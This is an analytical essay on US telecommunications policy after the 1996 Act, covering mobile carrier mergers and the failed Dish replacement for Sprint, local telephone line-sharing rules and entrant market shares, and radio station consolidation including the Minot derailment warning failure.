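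Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, describes the disagreement over who deserves the credit. Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, credits its auctions with launching the digital mobile industry, while Thierer credits economic freedom and regulators' restraint. The FCC did show restraint on prices, but it was very active on entry, deciding how many licenses to create and who could buy them.

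The investment record cannot settle the argument. In the same volume, the economist John Mayo puts private investment since 1996 at more than $2 trillion, but that total covers the whole communications industry, including landline networks that remained under much heavier rules.

### From six national carriers to three

New companies entered the market while hundreds of mergers combined local networks. By 2001 six national carriers served about 85% of subscribers: Verizon, Cingular, AT&T Wireless, Sprint, Nextel and T-Mobile. No other country had as many national networks.

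The mobile industry was nevertheless concentrated. The average HHI across local markets was 2,450 in 2000 and 2,706 in 2005, according to *No 'Cozy Triopoly'*, a 2024 article by Hazlett and Crandall in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*. Both figures are below the minimum of 5,000 for a market with two companies, but well above the current threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Mobile companies competed hard despite this concentration.

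Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and later took the AT&T name. Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005. These mergers left four national carriers, and prices kept falling. The government's price index for wireless service fell nearly 60% between early 1999 and early 2018, before adjusting for general inflation. Hazlett and Crandall argue that the two mergers sped up the move to faster 3G networks.

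General antitrust law kept a fourth major mobile carrier in the United States for most of a decade. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011, and AT&T gave up. In 2014, regulators blocked another merger that would have cut the number of major carriers from four to three. *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint* recounts that between 2012 and 2016, European governments allowed such mergers in Austria, Ireland, Germany and Italy, but the ones proposed in Britain and Denmark did not go ahead.

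In 2019 the Justice Department and several states sued to stop T-Mobile, then the third-largest carrier, from buying Sprint, the fourth. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, they alleged that the purchase would leave only three national carriers with their own networks. The Justice Department settled on terms meant to create a replacement for Sprint, and T-Mobile completed the purchase in April 2020.

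### Dish as a replacement for Sprint

The replacement was Dish Network, a satellite television company that owned spectrum but had no mobile customers. *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019) reported that Dish would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, including Boost Mobile and 9.3 million customers, and $3.6 billion for spectrum. It could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. Dish also promised the FCC that its network would be able to serve 70% of the population by June 2023, and it faced penalties of up to $2.2 billion if it failed.

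Dish therefore depended on the company it was supposed to challenge. By September 2023 the two were in a dispute over the spectrum purchase. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that the settlement's complexity and "myriad entanglements" raised the risk that it would fail to replace the lost competition.

It did fail. The FCC reported in a July 2026 order that Dish and its affiliates spent more than $13 billion on their network between 2020 and 2025. Yet the number of mobile subscribers at EchoStar, Dish's parent company, fell from 9.4 million in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024. Only 1.3 million of EchoStar's customers were using its own network in May 2025, according to the FCC's earlier order, *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026).

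That same month the FCC opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar had built enough of its network and was using its spectrum. EchoStar then agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for a total of more than $40 billion, according to Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network*. The FCC approved the sales on May 12, 2026, on condition that EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for companies that had built and supplied the network. Dish Wireless filed for bankruptcy on June 30. Two weeks later a federal judge ended EchoStar's duty to run its own network, and AT&T completed its $23 billion purchase in July. Boost Mobile remains as a brand that relies on AT&T's towers.

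Dish argues that the FCC forced it to make the sale that ended the experiment, while American Tower, one of the companies it owes rent, says the sale was voluntary, according to Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network* (2026). The inquiry may have determined when Dish sold, but Dish had been losing customers for years before it.

The FCC's review of the AT&T sale also shows how much its approach to spectrum has changed since the 1990s. It now has no fixed limit on how much a company can hold, but it looks more closely at a purchase if the buyer would hold about a third of the usable spectrum in a market. In areas with about 65% of the population, AT&T would hold a third or more of the low-frequency spectrum, which reaches farther and penetrates buildings better. The FCC judged the risk to competition low, in part because Verizon and T-Mobile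 also held plenty of this spectrum.

SpaceX may become the fourth competitor that Dish did not become. In October 2026 it agreed to buy more spectrum and said it would "become a major mobile carrier in the U.S.", according to CBS News' *SpaceX says Starlink is set to become a "major mobile carrier"*. The deal is worth $8 billion, but it is unclear how or when a nationwide network will take shape (Oberoi 2026, *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*).

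### Prices and quality after the merger

Hazlett and Crandall report that customers paid lower prices for better service after T-Mobile bought Sprint. The longer study, *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, finds that prices, investment, service quality, market shares and profits are "consistent with the thesis" that customers gained. It also finds that Dish had no plausible effect on competition. If so, the three remaining carriers and the cable companies that resell mobile service kept prices down.

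The consultancy Rewheel reached the opposite conclusion about prices. It compared plans with 50 gigabytes of data across countries and found that American prices stopped falling after the merger, or fell much more slowly, while prices elsewhere kept dropping. Total Telecom's *US mobile customers harmed by T-Mobile's Sprint purchase, according to report* also reports Rewheel's finding that monthly prices are two to three times higher in countries with three networks than in countries with four. That comparison is weak evidence about the merger because the countries differ in wages, geography and much else. The change in the American trend is more relevant, though it could have had other causes.

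Inflation may account for part of the disagreement. A plan that cost the same in dollars in 2025 as in 2020 had become about a fifth cheaper relative to other goods. The government's price index for wireless service fell 3.6% in the year to March 2026, less than the average decline of roughly 4.5% a year between 1999 and 2018. One year's figure cannot show what prices would have been if Sprint were still in business.

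Studies of earlier mergers also disagree about prices. In a review for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Fruits, Hurwitz and colleagues examined 18 studies of concentration in mobile markets. Of the ten that looked at specific mergers, about half found that prices fell in the short term and half found that they rose. Researchers who studied the same merger sometimes disagreed widely.

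## Local telephone competition under the Telecommunications Act of 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at first regulated local telephone service closely, although supporters of light-touch rules often cite it. Congress opened local monopolies to competition, stopped states from protecting them, and made incumbents lease parts of their networks to competitors at prices set by regulators. The FCC withdrew the most important leasing duty in 2005. The years before and after that change allow a rough comparison, although the dot-com boom and bust, mobile phones and the internet transformed the industry at the same time.

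### The monopolies that Congress opened

Until 1984, AT&T ran most of the country's telephone system. It then split up to settle a federal antitrust suit. Seven regional companies, known as the Bell companies, took over local service, each with a near-monopoly in its own territory. AT&T kept long distance, where it competed with MCI, Sprint and several hundred smaller companies. The settlement kept the Bells out of long distance, because a company that controls the only line into a home can obstruct any rival that needs the line to complete its calls. A federal judge, Harold Greene, enforced the ban. Jamison recounts that the Bells filed thousands of requests for exceptions, and that the backlog made the court a slow substitute for a regulator.

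By the 1990s both the long-distance companies and the Bells wanted a new law. The long-distance companies paid the Bells access charges for carrying the local part of each call. These charges made up about 45% of the long-distance companies' costs, and Jamison puts the markup over the cost of carrying an extra call at several hundred percent. The states held down the Bells' local prices, and the Bells wanted a share of the more profitable long-distance business. State commissions also disagreed about whether to allow competition for short toll calls, according to Mayo, so AT&T had to argue similar cases at the FCC and in fifty states.

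### What the Act removed and what it required

Yoo and Keung (2022), in *The Political Dynamics of Legislative Reform*, describe the Act as a political bargain in which each part of the industry won entry to other markets and in return opened its own. Congress overrode state and local laws that kept companies out of the telephone business. Thierer, who is critical of most of the Act's telephone rules, counts this preemption among its two most important elements. (The other is Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms.)

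The states kept a large role, however. A newcomer first had to negotiate with the incumbent. If they couldn't agree, the state commission settled the terms and set the prices, using a method the FCC prescribed. The rule on who could enter the business was therefore the same nationwide, but the prices newcomers paid incumbents varied by state.

Every local telephone company, new or old, had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies, and had to pay other companies for completing its customers' calls. Incumbents also had to connect their networks with rivals' networks, sell rivals finished telephone service at a wholesale discount, and lease them individual parts of the network. A newcomer could therefore resell the incumbent's service, lease parts of its network, or build its own network. The Congressional Research Service's *Local Telephone Competition* describes these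 three routes, and many companies combined them. A company that owned a switch, the equipment that routes calls, might lease only the wire to each customer's home. A company with no network could lease everything, including the switching, and compete mainly on price and marketing.

### How regulators priced a leased line

Congress said that lease prices should reflect cost, but not how to measure it. In 1996 the FCC chose forward-looking cost, which is what it would cost to provide each part of the network with the most efficient technology available at the time. Regulators assumed that the incumbent's exchange buildings would stay where they were and that the rest of the network would be built from scratch.

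Suppose an incumbent once spent $1,200 on a customer's line, and an efficient company could build the same line now for $800. Regulators who base the price on the $800 would allow 15% of it a year, or $120, for investors' return and depreciation. Maintenance adds $36 and a share of overheads $12, for a total of $168 a year, so a newcomer would pay $14 a month to lease the line. If regulators used the original $1,200 instead, return and depreciation would be $180 a year and the price $19 a month.

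The $5 difference was the heart of the dispute. The incumbents argued that they had spent the $1,200 with regulators' approval and could not recover it at $14. The long-distance companies replied that customers should not have to pay for old inefficiencies, and that a price based on today's costs would lead a newcomer to build its own line wherever it could do so for less. (Forward-looking cost does not always favor the newcomer. If copper and labor had become more expensive, or the incumbent had already written off most of an old line, it could give the higher price.)

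The incumbents also had a more general objection about risk. If new technology later cut the cost of building the line to $600, the same calculation would give a price of $11.50, and the incumbent would have to accept it. The newcomer could usually stop leasing if its customers left. An incumbent that bears the losses on failed investments but has to share successful ones at cost has less reason to invest. Regulators could offset this by allowing a return above 15%, but nobody knew how much higher it should be.

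### Long distance as the Bells' reward

A Bell company could sell long distance to its local customers once the FCC found, state by state, that it had opened its local market. The checklist in the U.S. Code includes connecting with rivals' networks, giving them access to telephone poles, and leasing them the line to the customer's premises separately. Hundt, who chaired the FCC at the time, writes that the plan was to give long-distance companies time to enter the local market while the Bells complied and waited for approval.

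The first approval, for New York in December 1999, suggests that the incentive worked. The FCC reported that entrants' lines in the state rose from 1.2 million to 2.8 million over the following year, and that their share of lines was more than double the national average. In Texas, entrants added about 645,000 lines in the six months after the Bell company there won approval. The approvals may not have caused this growth, since the Bells applied first in states where regulators had already pushed them to open their local markets. But the prospect of long-distance revenue gave the Bells a reason to cooperate that a fine probably would not have.

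By December 2003 the Bells had approval to sell long-distance service throughout their territories, so the FCC could no longer use that approval as a reward and had little else to offer them.

### How the courts and the FCC ended most of the sharing

The incumbents challenged the leasing rules almost as soon as the FCC issued them. A federal appeals court suspended the pricing rules in October 1996 and struck them down the next year, holding that prices were a matter for the states. The case reached the Supreme Court as AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board, decided in January 1999, in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Act was "in many important respects a model of ambiguity". The Court reversed the appeals court on pricing but rejected the FCC's list of network parts that incumbents had to lease, because the agency had not properly considered whether rivals needed each one.

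The FCC issued a new list later in 1999. In May 2002, the Supreme Court upheld the forward-looking price formula and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the new list. By then, incumbents and entrants had spent six years uncertain about what the law required. Thierer counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in the FCC's three main orders on the subject.

The third of those orders, released in August 2003, freed incumbents from most duties to share new fiber lines to homes and left state commissions to decide where rivals still needed to lease switching. The appeals court ruled in March 2004 that the FCC could not hand that decision to the states. The Bush administration chose not to appeal, and in July AT&T announced that it would stop seeking new residential customers. In rules released in February 2005, the FCC ended the duty to lease switching for homes and small businesses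 and gave entrants a year to move their existing customers. Incumbents still had to lease the bare wire in most places, but a company without its own switch no longer had a regulated way into the market.

In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a company does not break antitrust law merely by failing in its duties under the 1996 Act. The case arose from complaints that Verizon had filled rivals' orders in New York slowly or not at all. After federal and state regulators made Verizon pay $13 million, a law firm that bought its local service from AT&T sued Verizon under antitrust law on behalf of AT&T's customers. The justices reasoned that antitrust law rarely requires a company to help its competitors, and that there was less need for it to do so where a regulator was already enforcing a duty to share. WilmerHale's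 *Antitrust Update* (2004) notes that the opinion limits when antitrust law will require a company to assist its rivals.

Thirteen months later the FCC ended the duty to lease switching. The Court had based its narrow view of antitrust duties partly on the presence of a regulator, but that view remained in force after the FCC ended the leasing duty. This counts against the argument that general law can replace industry rules, at least where rivals depend on a network that one company owns.

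### Entrants' share of telephone lines

The FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008) counts lines at six-month intervals and shows how many lines entrants leased complete with switching and how many they ran over their own wires. The entrants' other lines were mostly resold service and wires leased without switching.

| Date | Entrants' lines (millions) | Entrants' share of all lines | Leased with switching (millions) | Entrants' own wires (millions) |
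|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 8.2 | 4.3% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| December 2000 | 14.9 | 7.7% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| December 2002 | 24.9 | 13.1% | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| June 2004 | 32.0 | 17.8% | 17.1 | 7.5 |
| June 2005 | 34.0 | 19.1% | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| December 2006 | 28.6 | 17.1% | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| December 2007 | 28.7 | 18.1% | 5.5 | 11.7 |

Entrants' share quadrupled in under five years, and most of the growth came from leasing. After the FCC's retreat, the number of lines leased with switching fell by two-thirds. Entrants' overall share held up better, partly because cable companies began selling telephone service and partly because the incumbents were losing landline customers to mobile phones. The total number of landlines fell from 192 million at the end of 2000 to 158 million at the end of 2007, when Americans had 249 million mobile subscriptions.

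The FCC began counting small companies in June 2005, which added roughly two million entrant lines, so the rise to the 19.1% peak may reflect better counting more than new customers. Later, when incumbents bought entrants in their own territories, the FCC counted the acquired lines as the incumbents'. Some of the later decline therefore came from mergers rather than customers switching companies.

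At the end of 2007, new companies served 7.4% of all lines over their own wires. Yoo and Keung conclude that the telephone provisions failed to create local competition, which came from mobile phones instead. That conclusion is too harsh for the years up to 2005, when millions of households bought local service from a new company. But much of that competition depended on the established companies' duty to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and it ended when that duty did.

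### The collapse of 2000–2002

Investors lost heavily on the new telephone companies well before the FCC's retreat. Covad, NorthPoint and Rhythms, which leased copper lines to sell fast internet service, all filed for bankruptcy in 2001. XO, which had built its own fiber networks in cities, followed in June 2002. A month later WorldCom, the owner of MCI, filed what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history after disclosing a huge accounting fraud.

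Jamison argues that companies built on the leasing rules grew quickly and then disappeared because they had little to set them apart from the incumbent and litigation delayed their revenue. This fits the companies that leased copper lines, but Winstar and Teligent, which connected office buildings by radio to avoid needing the incumbents' wires, also went bankrupt in 2001. Companies of both types had borrowed expecting demand to grow much faster than it did, and lenders stopped funding them all at about the same time.

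Regulation encouraged some weak business plans. When two telephone companies exchanged calls, the one whose customers placed more of them paid the other. Dial-up internet providers received calls all day and placed almost none, so a telephone company that signed them up as customers could collect large payments from the Bells. Hundt describes this as a deliberate subsidy for internet access, made larger because the Bells had set the price of completing a call far above its cost. The price later fell, which reduced some entrants' income.

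The bankruptcies did not cut off many customers. Entrants' lines rose from 14.9 million to 24.9 million between the end of 2000 and the end of 2002, and the number of entrants large enough to report to the FCC rose from 89 to 112. Many companies kept operating in bankruptcy or sold their networks to others. However, entrants leased almost three-quarters of the additional lines with switching included. Only about an eighth ran over their own wires, since few investors would pay for construction by then.

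### How seven Bell companies became three

While newcomers were trying to enter, the Bells were buying each other. Southwestern Bell, later SBC, bought Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. Bell Atlantic merged with Nynex in 1997 and became Verizon in 2000 when it merged with GTE, a large independent telephone company. Qwest bought US West, another Bell, the same year.

The 1996 bargain was based on the expectation that long-distance companies would enter local markets, and AT&T was the main one to try. In 1997 it discussed a merger with SBC, which FCC Chairman Reed Hundt publicly called "unthinkable" because AT&T had promised for years to compete with the Bells. AT&T then spent heavily on cable companies in order to sell telephone service over their wires, but had to sell them when its share price fell. SBC bought what remained of AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon completed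 its purchase of MCI in January 2006, and the new AT&T bought BellSouth that December. By then three companies owned all seven original Bells, and two of those companies had bought the Bells' strongest challengers in local service, the old AT&T and MCI.

At the end of 2007 the three companies served 68% of the country's landlines. AT&T and Verizon also controlled the two largest mobile companies, so a household that gave up its landline for a mobile phone often stayed with the same parent company.

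Hundt says the FCC urged the Justice Department to limit the Bell mergers but could not persuade its antitrust lawyers, who saw geographic monopolies joining to form larger ones. The usual measure of market concentration, the HHI, supported the lawyers' view, because it does not change in any town when companies that serve different towns merge. But the neighboring Bell was one of the few companies with the money and skill to build a rival network, so each merger removed a potential competitor. Jamison sees the mergers as the natural result of dismantling an industry structure that the law had frozen for decades. This is a fair account of why local and long-distance companies combined, since customers had stopped caring about the distinction, but a weaker defense of mergers between two local monopolies.

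### What $2.2 trillion of investment shows

Mayo's figure of more than $2 trillion comes from the *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) by USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies. USTelecom added up the capital expenditure of the major telephone, mobile and cable companies and got $2.2 trillion. This total shows that the industry kept investing on a large scale under several sets of rules, but not how much of the money went into local telephone competition or what companies would have spent under another law. Mayo acknowledges that consumers might have done even better without the Act, and that credible studies of the question are exceedingly difficult.

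The yearly averages are more informative than the total, and they don't support the growth claim well. Companies invested an average of $85.6 billion a year from 1996 to 2001 and $65.8 billion from 2002 to 2008, a fall of 23%. The average then rose to $69.2 billion in 2009–2013, $78.0 billion in 2014–2019 and $90.4 billion in 2020–2024. USTelecom labels the first period "Light-Touch Regulation & Dot-Com Boom", but those were the years when incumbents had to lease their networks most widely. Investment was lower in 2002–2008, when the FCC withdrew that requirement.

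This does not mean that forced sharing raised investment, because the bubble inflated spending before 2001 and the crash depressed it afterward, and both would probably have happened under any leasing rules. USTelecom also does not mention adjusting for inflation. If it did not adjust, the average for 2020–2024 was about 40% below that of 1996–2001 in real terms, because consumer prices rose by more than 70% between the two periods. Network equipment improved over the same years, so companies could build far more capacity with less money.

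### Did forced sharing prevent competition?

Thierer compares the leasing rules to central planning and says they set back investment for a time and benefited lawyers more than the public. Jamison adds that competition is a process of discovery, which regulators cannot design in advance. In their view, rivals had little reason to build their own networks while they could rent the incumbents' cheaply, and incumbents had little reason to improve networks they would have to share.

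Hundt defends the rules as a way to open a closed market but concedes that the planned exchange of customers between local and long-distance companies did not happen. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, says that "scale won" after 1996 and concludes that competition requires constant vigilance over the companies that control essential facilities. His essay defends policing incumbents more than it defends any particular leasing price.

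The FCC's line counts don't fully support either side. If cheap leasing had been the main obstacle to construction, entrants should have built more once it ended. The number of lines they owned did rise, from 7.5 million in June 2004 to 11.7 million at the end of 2007. But lines over cable companies' wires grew by 5 million, which more than accounts for the increase. Entrants' other owned lines fell from about 4.1 million to 3.3 million, though the FCC's reclassification after the mergers may explain some of that drop. Few new local networks followed, except from companies that already had wires into homes.

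Defenders of sharing hoped that entrants would win customers over leased lines first and build their own networks later. Instead, entrants grew more dependent on leasing, and the share of their lines that ran over their own wires fell from 35% at the end of 2000 to 23% in mid-2004. Hundt and Wheeler could fairly reply that this approach never had a proper trial, because the rules were in court for most of the time they existed and no lender could count on them.

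The parts of the Act that survived helped cable succeed. Cable companies could use their own wires instead of leasing the incumbent's, but they still needed to exchange calls with its customers, and new subscribers wanted to keep their old numbers. The Act guaranteed both, and it stopped cities from keeping cable companies out of the telephone business. As with mobile service, competition lasted longest where rivals had their own networks and regulators made the incumbent connect with them.

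### Studies of sharing, at home and abroad

Formal studies of the American rules also disagree, and companies with a stake in the outcome paid for some of them. In *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment* (2004), Robert Crandall and colleagues compared states and found that entrants' own lines grew faster relative to leased lines where leasing cost more. Jamison relies on this study, which supports the claim that cheap leasing shifts entrants away from building, but the ratio of owned to leased lines would also fall if leasing grew quickly while construction continued unchanged. In *Stimulating Investment and the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, a 2002 study for AT&T, Robert Willig and colleagues reported that incumbents invested more where lease prices were lower, possibly because competition pushed them to.

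European countries kept their sharing rules after the United States had dropped most of its own, so they offer a longer trial. The comparison is loose because companies there used leased lines largely to sell broadband. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. They found that stronger sharing rules reduced investment by incumbents and by the average entrant, but total investment by entrants rose because there were more of them. This is the best evidence for Thierer and Jamison's view that sharing discourages investment, although it also suggests that sharing attracts new companies.

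Britain's experience was more favorable. Its regulator pressed BT, the former monopoly, to run its local network from 2006 as a separate division that served rivals on equal terms. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven, 2015) used detailed local data to compare areas with and without entrants that leased BT's lines. Entry increased broadband subscriptions only in the early years, but it kept improving service quality because entrants installed better equipment on those lines. Competition from cable, which had its own wires and no duty to share them, increased both subscriptions and quality.

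## Radio after the national ownership limit was lifted in 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, best known for opening local telephone markets, also ended the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own. Radio is the clearest case of consolidation because the rule changed at once while the technology hardly changed. In 2001 stations still sent the same kind of AM and FM signals to the same receivers as in 1995, and satellite radio and music streaming were only getting started. Radio licensing was already federal, so the case offers no evidence about patchworks of state rules.

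### What Congress removed and what it kept

The FCC, which licenses every radio station, had long limited how many stations one company could own in a local market, to promote diversity and competition. Until 1992 the usual limit was one AM and one FM station. By 1995 a company could own up to two of each in a market with at least 15 stations, or up to three stations in a smaller market. It could own up to 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationwide.

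The 1996 Act abolished the national limit and raised the local ones, which depend on the size of the market:

| Commercial stations in the market | Most that one company may own | Most on either AM or FM |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 8 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 to 29 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 or fewer | 5, and no more than half the stations | 3 |

Broadcasters gave up little in return for the end of the national ownership limit. Yoo and Keung describe them as major beneficiaries of the 1996 Act, which also extended their licenses to eight years and made renewal more likely.

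The 1996 Act made it easier for radio companies to buy competitors but, unlike the mobile auctions, did not add many new ones. Congress did not make it easier for new companies to start a station, and in most large cities existing stations already occupied nearly all the usable frequencies. When the FCC created a class of low-power FM stations in 2000, established broadcasters objected, and Congress sharply restricted the new stations within the year.

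### From 40 stations to more than 1,200

About 2,100 stations changed hands in 1996, for $15 billion, according to Macmillan's *Radio Ownership*, a textbook chapter. Clear Channel, a Texas company, grew from about 40 stations to more than 1,200 by the early 2000s, partly by buying groups that had themselves just merged. When Clear Channel bought AMFM, one of the largest of these groups, in 2000, the Justice Department made it sell 99 stations. Antitrust law limited some local overlaps but did not stop a company from owning thirty times as many stations as the old national limit allowed.

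The number of radio owners fell 39% in the eleven years after the Act, mostly in the first few, according to an FCC staff study by the economist George Williams, summarized in Radio World's *Radio Since 1996*. Macmillan's figures show a decline of a third, from 6,600 owners in 1995 to about 4,400 in 2005. Williams started from a lower total, about 5,100, so the two sources probably define an owner differently, but the declines are similar in size. *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation*, a policy paper fairly favorable to the Act, reports that Clear Channel and nine other companies reached two-thirds of the national audience by about 2003. In *Senate Hearing 108-903*, even a senator who professed a firm belief in free markets called the consolidation "unprecedented".

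The number of companies that own stations in town matters more to a local advertiser, such as a car dealer. The average metropolitan market had about 13.5 owners in 1996 and 10 in 2002, according to an earlier FCC staff review, and by then the two largest typically collected about three-quarters of radio advertising revenue. Two companies with 37.5% each would alone contribute 2 × 37.5², or about 2,800, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), enough to make the market highly concentrated. The index overstates radio companies' power if advertisers can easily switch to newspapers or television.

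Radio revenue grew after the Act, from $12.3 billion to $19.6 billion in 2003. *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* treats this 59% increase as a policy success. But the whole economy grew by about 42% between 1996 and 2003, before adjusting for inflation, so most of the increase was in line with general economic growth. Some of the rest came from higher advertising prices. Over the eleven years that Williams studied, advertising rates nearly doubled, while consumer prices rose by about a third and people listened to less radio.

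### Why one owner may offer more formats than several

Economists had known since a 1952 article by Peter Steiner that a single owner can have good reason to offer more variety than competitors would. But critics of the mergers expected programs to become more alike.

Suppose a town has two stations and 100 listeners, 78 of whom want pop music and 22 country. If the stations have separate owners, both will play pop and get 39 listeners each, because a switch to country would attract only 22. A company that owns both gains nothing from a second pop station, which would only take listeners from the first, so it will play country on one and reach all 100 people. But if the country fans would put up with pop, a single owner could play pop on both stations and keep everyone.

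Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel studied how radio mergers affected variety in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001). The 1996 Act let companies own more stations in markets that had more stations, so the rule changed more in some cities than in others. They used this difference to estimate the effect of mergers in about 240 markets between 1993 and 1997. They found that consolidation reduced the entry of new stations but increased the number of formats relative to the number of stations. They also found some evidence that the total number of formats rose.

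Stations under one owner tended to have similar but not identical formats, such as two kinds of rock. Berry and Waldfogel inferred that owners were filling gaps that a newcomer might otherwise have used. Listeners may have gained variety partly because owners were keeping competitors out.

This is a strong study because the comparison does not depend on a national trend. Its main weakness is that it measures variety by format, a label that a station or trade publication chooses, and two labels can cover much the same music. *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* reports 254 formats in 2002, 7% more than when the Act passed. The Future of Music Coalition, which campaigns for musicians, found that some pairs of formats shared as much as 76% of their playlists.

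The coalition's best-known study is Peter DiCola's *False Premises, False Promises* (2006), a history of radio ownership. DiCola found that 15 formats made up 76% of commercial programming. Companies at or above the local ownership limit concentrated on eight formats, while small groups provided almost all the classical, jazz, bluegrass and folk, according to a summary by Giving Compass, a site for charitable donors. DiCola's index of local ownership fell from 97.1 in 1975 to 69.9 in 2005.

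These findings describe the industry well but are weaker evidence of what the Act caused. The index starts 21 years before the Act passed. Large companies may also have avoided jazz stations because those stations earned little, in which case small groups would have owned the jazz stations under any ownership rule.

Andrew Sweeting's *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010) avoided the problem of format labels by using data on the songs that stations played. Sweeting found that a company that bought two competing stations usually made their playlists less alike, as Steiner's argument predicts. But the playlists also became more like those of other companies' stations, so overall variety did not increase. The merged stations gained listeners, mostly from other stations in the same format.

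Tasneem Chipty's *Station Ownership and Programming in Radio* (2007), commissioned by the FCC, compared markets with different degrees of consolidation and found that the more concentrated ones offered no fewer formats. Markets differ in many ways besides ownership, so this is weaker evidence than Berry and Waldfogel's. An FCC staff study of playlists found that local listeners had about as wide a choice of songs in 2001 as in 1996. Together, the studies don't support the fear that mergers would make local radio much less varied, but they also don't show a large gain in variety when researchers count songs instead of formats.

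### Lower costs for owners and higher prices for advertisers

Radio companies sell their listeners' attention to advertisers, so a merger can affect the two groups differently. If a company runs fewer commercials so it can charge more for each, advertisers lose and listeners hear more music.

Przemysław Jeziorski's *Effects of Mergers in Two-Sided Markets* (2014) examined how the merger wave of 1996 to 2006 affected listeners and advertisers. Jeziorski used data from that period to estimate how listeners chose stations and how much advertisers would pay to reach them, and then calculated what would have happened without the mergers. The mergers left listeners slightly better off, mainly because the merged companies made their stations more varied, but left advertisers worse off. Companies had a lot of power over advertising prices in small markets but almost none in large ones, where advertisers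 had other choices.

FCC researchers Keith Brown and George Williams (2002) found a smaller effect on prices. They attributed only three or four percentage points of the large rise in advertising rates between 1996 and 2001 to local concentration, and most of the rise to economic growth. Chipty found no statistically significant effect. The competition claim is therefore fairly weak in small markets and stronger in large ones, though even in small markets the harm fell more on local businesses than on listeners.

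In a companion study, Jeziorski estimated that the mergers saved radio companies more than $1 billion a year, several times what advertisers lost. One sales team could serve six stations, and an announcer could record shows for stations in several cities. Jeziorski inferred the savings from the mergers companies chose to make, not from their accounts, assuming that they bought stations only when they expected to profit. If buyers were too optimistic, the estimate is too high, and the industry's later bankruptcies suggest that some were.

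Part of the saving came from having fewer people at each station, including at night. Neither of Jeziorski's studies puts a value on what extra staff might do in an emergency.

### The Minot derailment

At about 1:37 a.m. on January 18, 2002, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed just outside Minot, North Dakota. Five tank cars burst and released nearly 150,000 gallons of anhydrous ammonia, a farm fertilizer that forms a toxic cloud and burns the eyes and lungs. The cloud drifted over neighborhoods where about 11,600 people lived. One man died while trying to escape, 11 people were seriously injured and more than 300 had minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. The board blamed the derailment on the railroad's poor inspection and maintenance of its track.

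Clear Channel owned all six of Minot's commercial radio stations. One of them, KCJB, was the station officials were supposed to use for emergency warnings. The police could not reach it by phone, reportedly for more than an hour and a half. Residents who turned on their radios for instructions heard ordinary programs.

Several facts about the warning are in dispute. Clear Channel said an employee was in the building and calls from frightened residents had jammed the telephone lines. It also said the police should not have needed to telephone at all. The Emergency Alert System, which replaced an older national system in 1997, lets officials with the right equipment interrupt a broadcast directly. Clear Channel said the police had not set up their equipment properly. If so, even a well-run station could have broadcast the warning only if someone there had answered the telephone.

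It is also unclear how many people a prompt broadcast would have helped, because most residents were asleep and the derailment had cut power to nearby homes. No study has estimated how many injuries an earlier warning would have prevented.

The link to deregulation is weaker than many retellings suggest. The FCC had allowed stations to operate unattended since 1995, before Congress lifted the ownership limit, and a small independent station might also have played recorded programs at that hour to save money. Still, separate owners would have given the police more chances to reach someone. If each of six owners had a one-in-five chance of having someone available to answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. This assumes the owners staffed their stations independently, but in a small town they would all have faced the same shortage of overnight advertising.

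The FCC's definition of a market helped Clear Channel acquire all six stations. The Act let a company own no more than half the stations in a small market. But the FCC defined markets by overlapping signals, so distant stations counted too, which made Minot's market look much larger than it was. In 2003 the FCC began using the geographic markets defined by Arbitron, an audience-ratings company, where they existed.

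Minot is good evidence that a community can lose its backup when one company runs all its commercial stations, but it does little to show that the 1996 Act caused the failed warning. Existing rules and market incentives did not ensure that anyone would be ready to broadcast a warning, which counts against the safety claim, though the police department may have been partly responsible for the failure.

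### iHeart's bankruptcy and the FCC's 2026 review

Two private equity firms, Bain Capital and Thomas H. Lee Partners, bought Clear Channel in 2008 in a deal worth about $24 billion, most of it borrowed. Radio advertising then fell sharply in the recession, and listeners began moving to streaming services. The company renamed itself iHeartMedia in 2014 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2018 with about $20 billion of debt. Its stations stayed on the air, and it left bankruptcy in May 2019 after shedding about $10 billion of that debt. Cumulus, the second-largest radio company by number of stations, had filed for bankruptcy a few months before iHeart.

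The immediate cause of iHeart's bankruptcy was its buyout debt, so the bankruptcy does not show that large radio groups were inefficient. But iHeart could grow that large only because the national limit had been lifted, and its size did not protect it from new technology.

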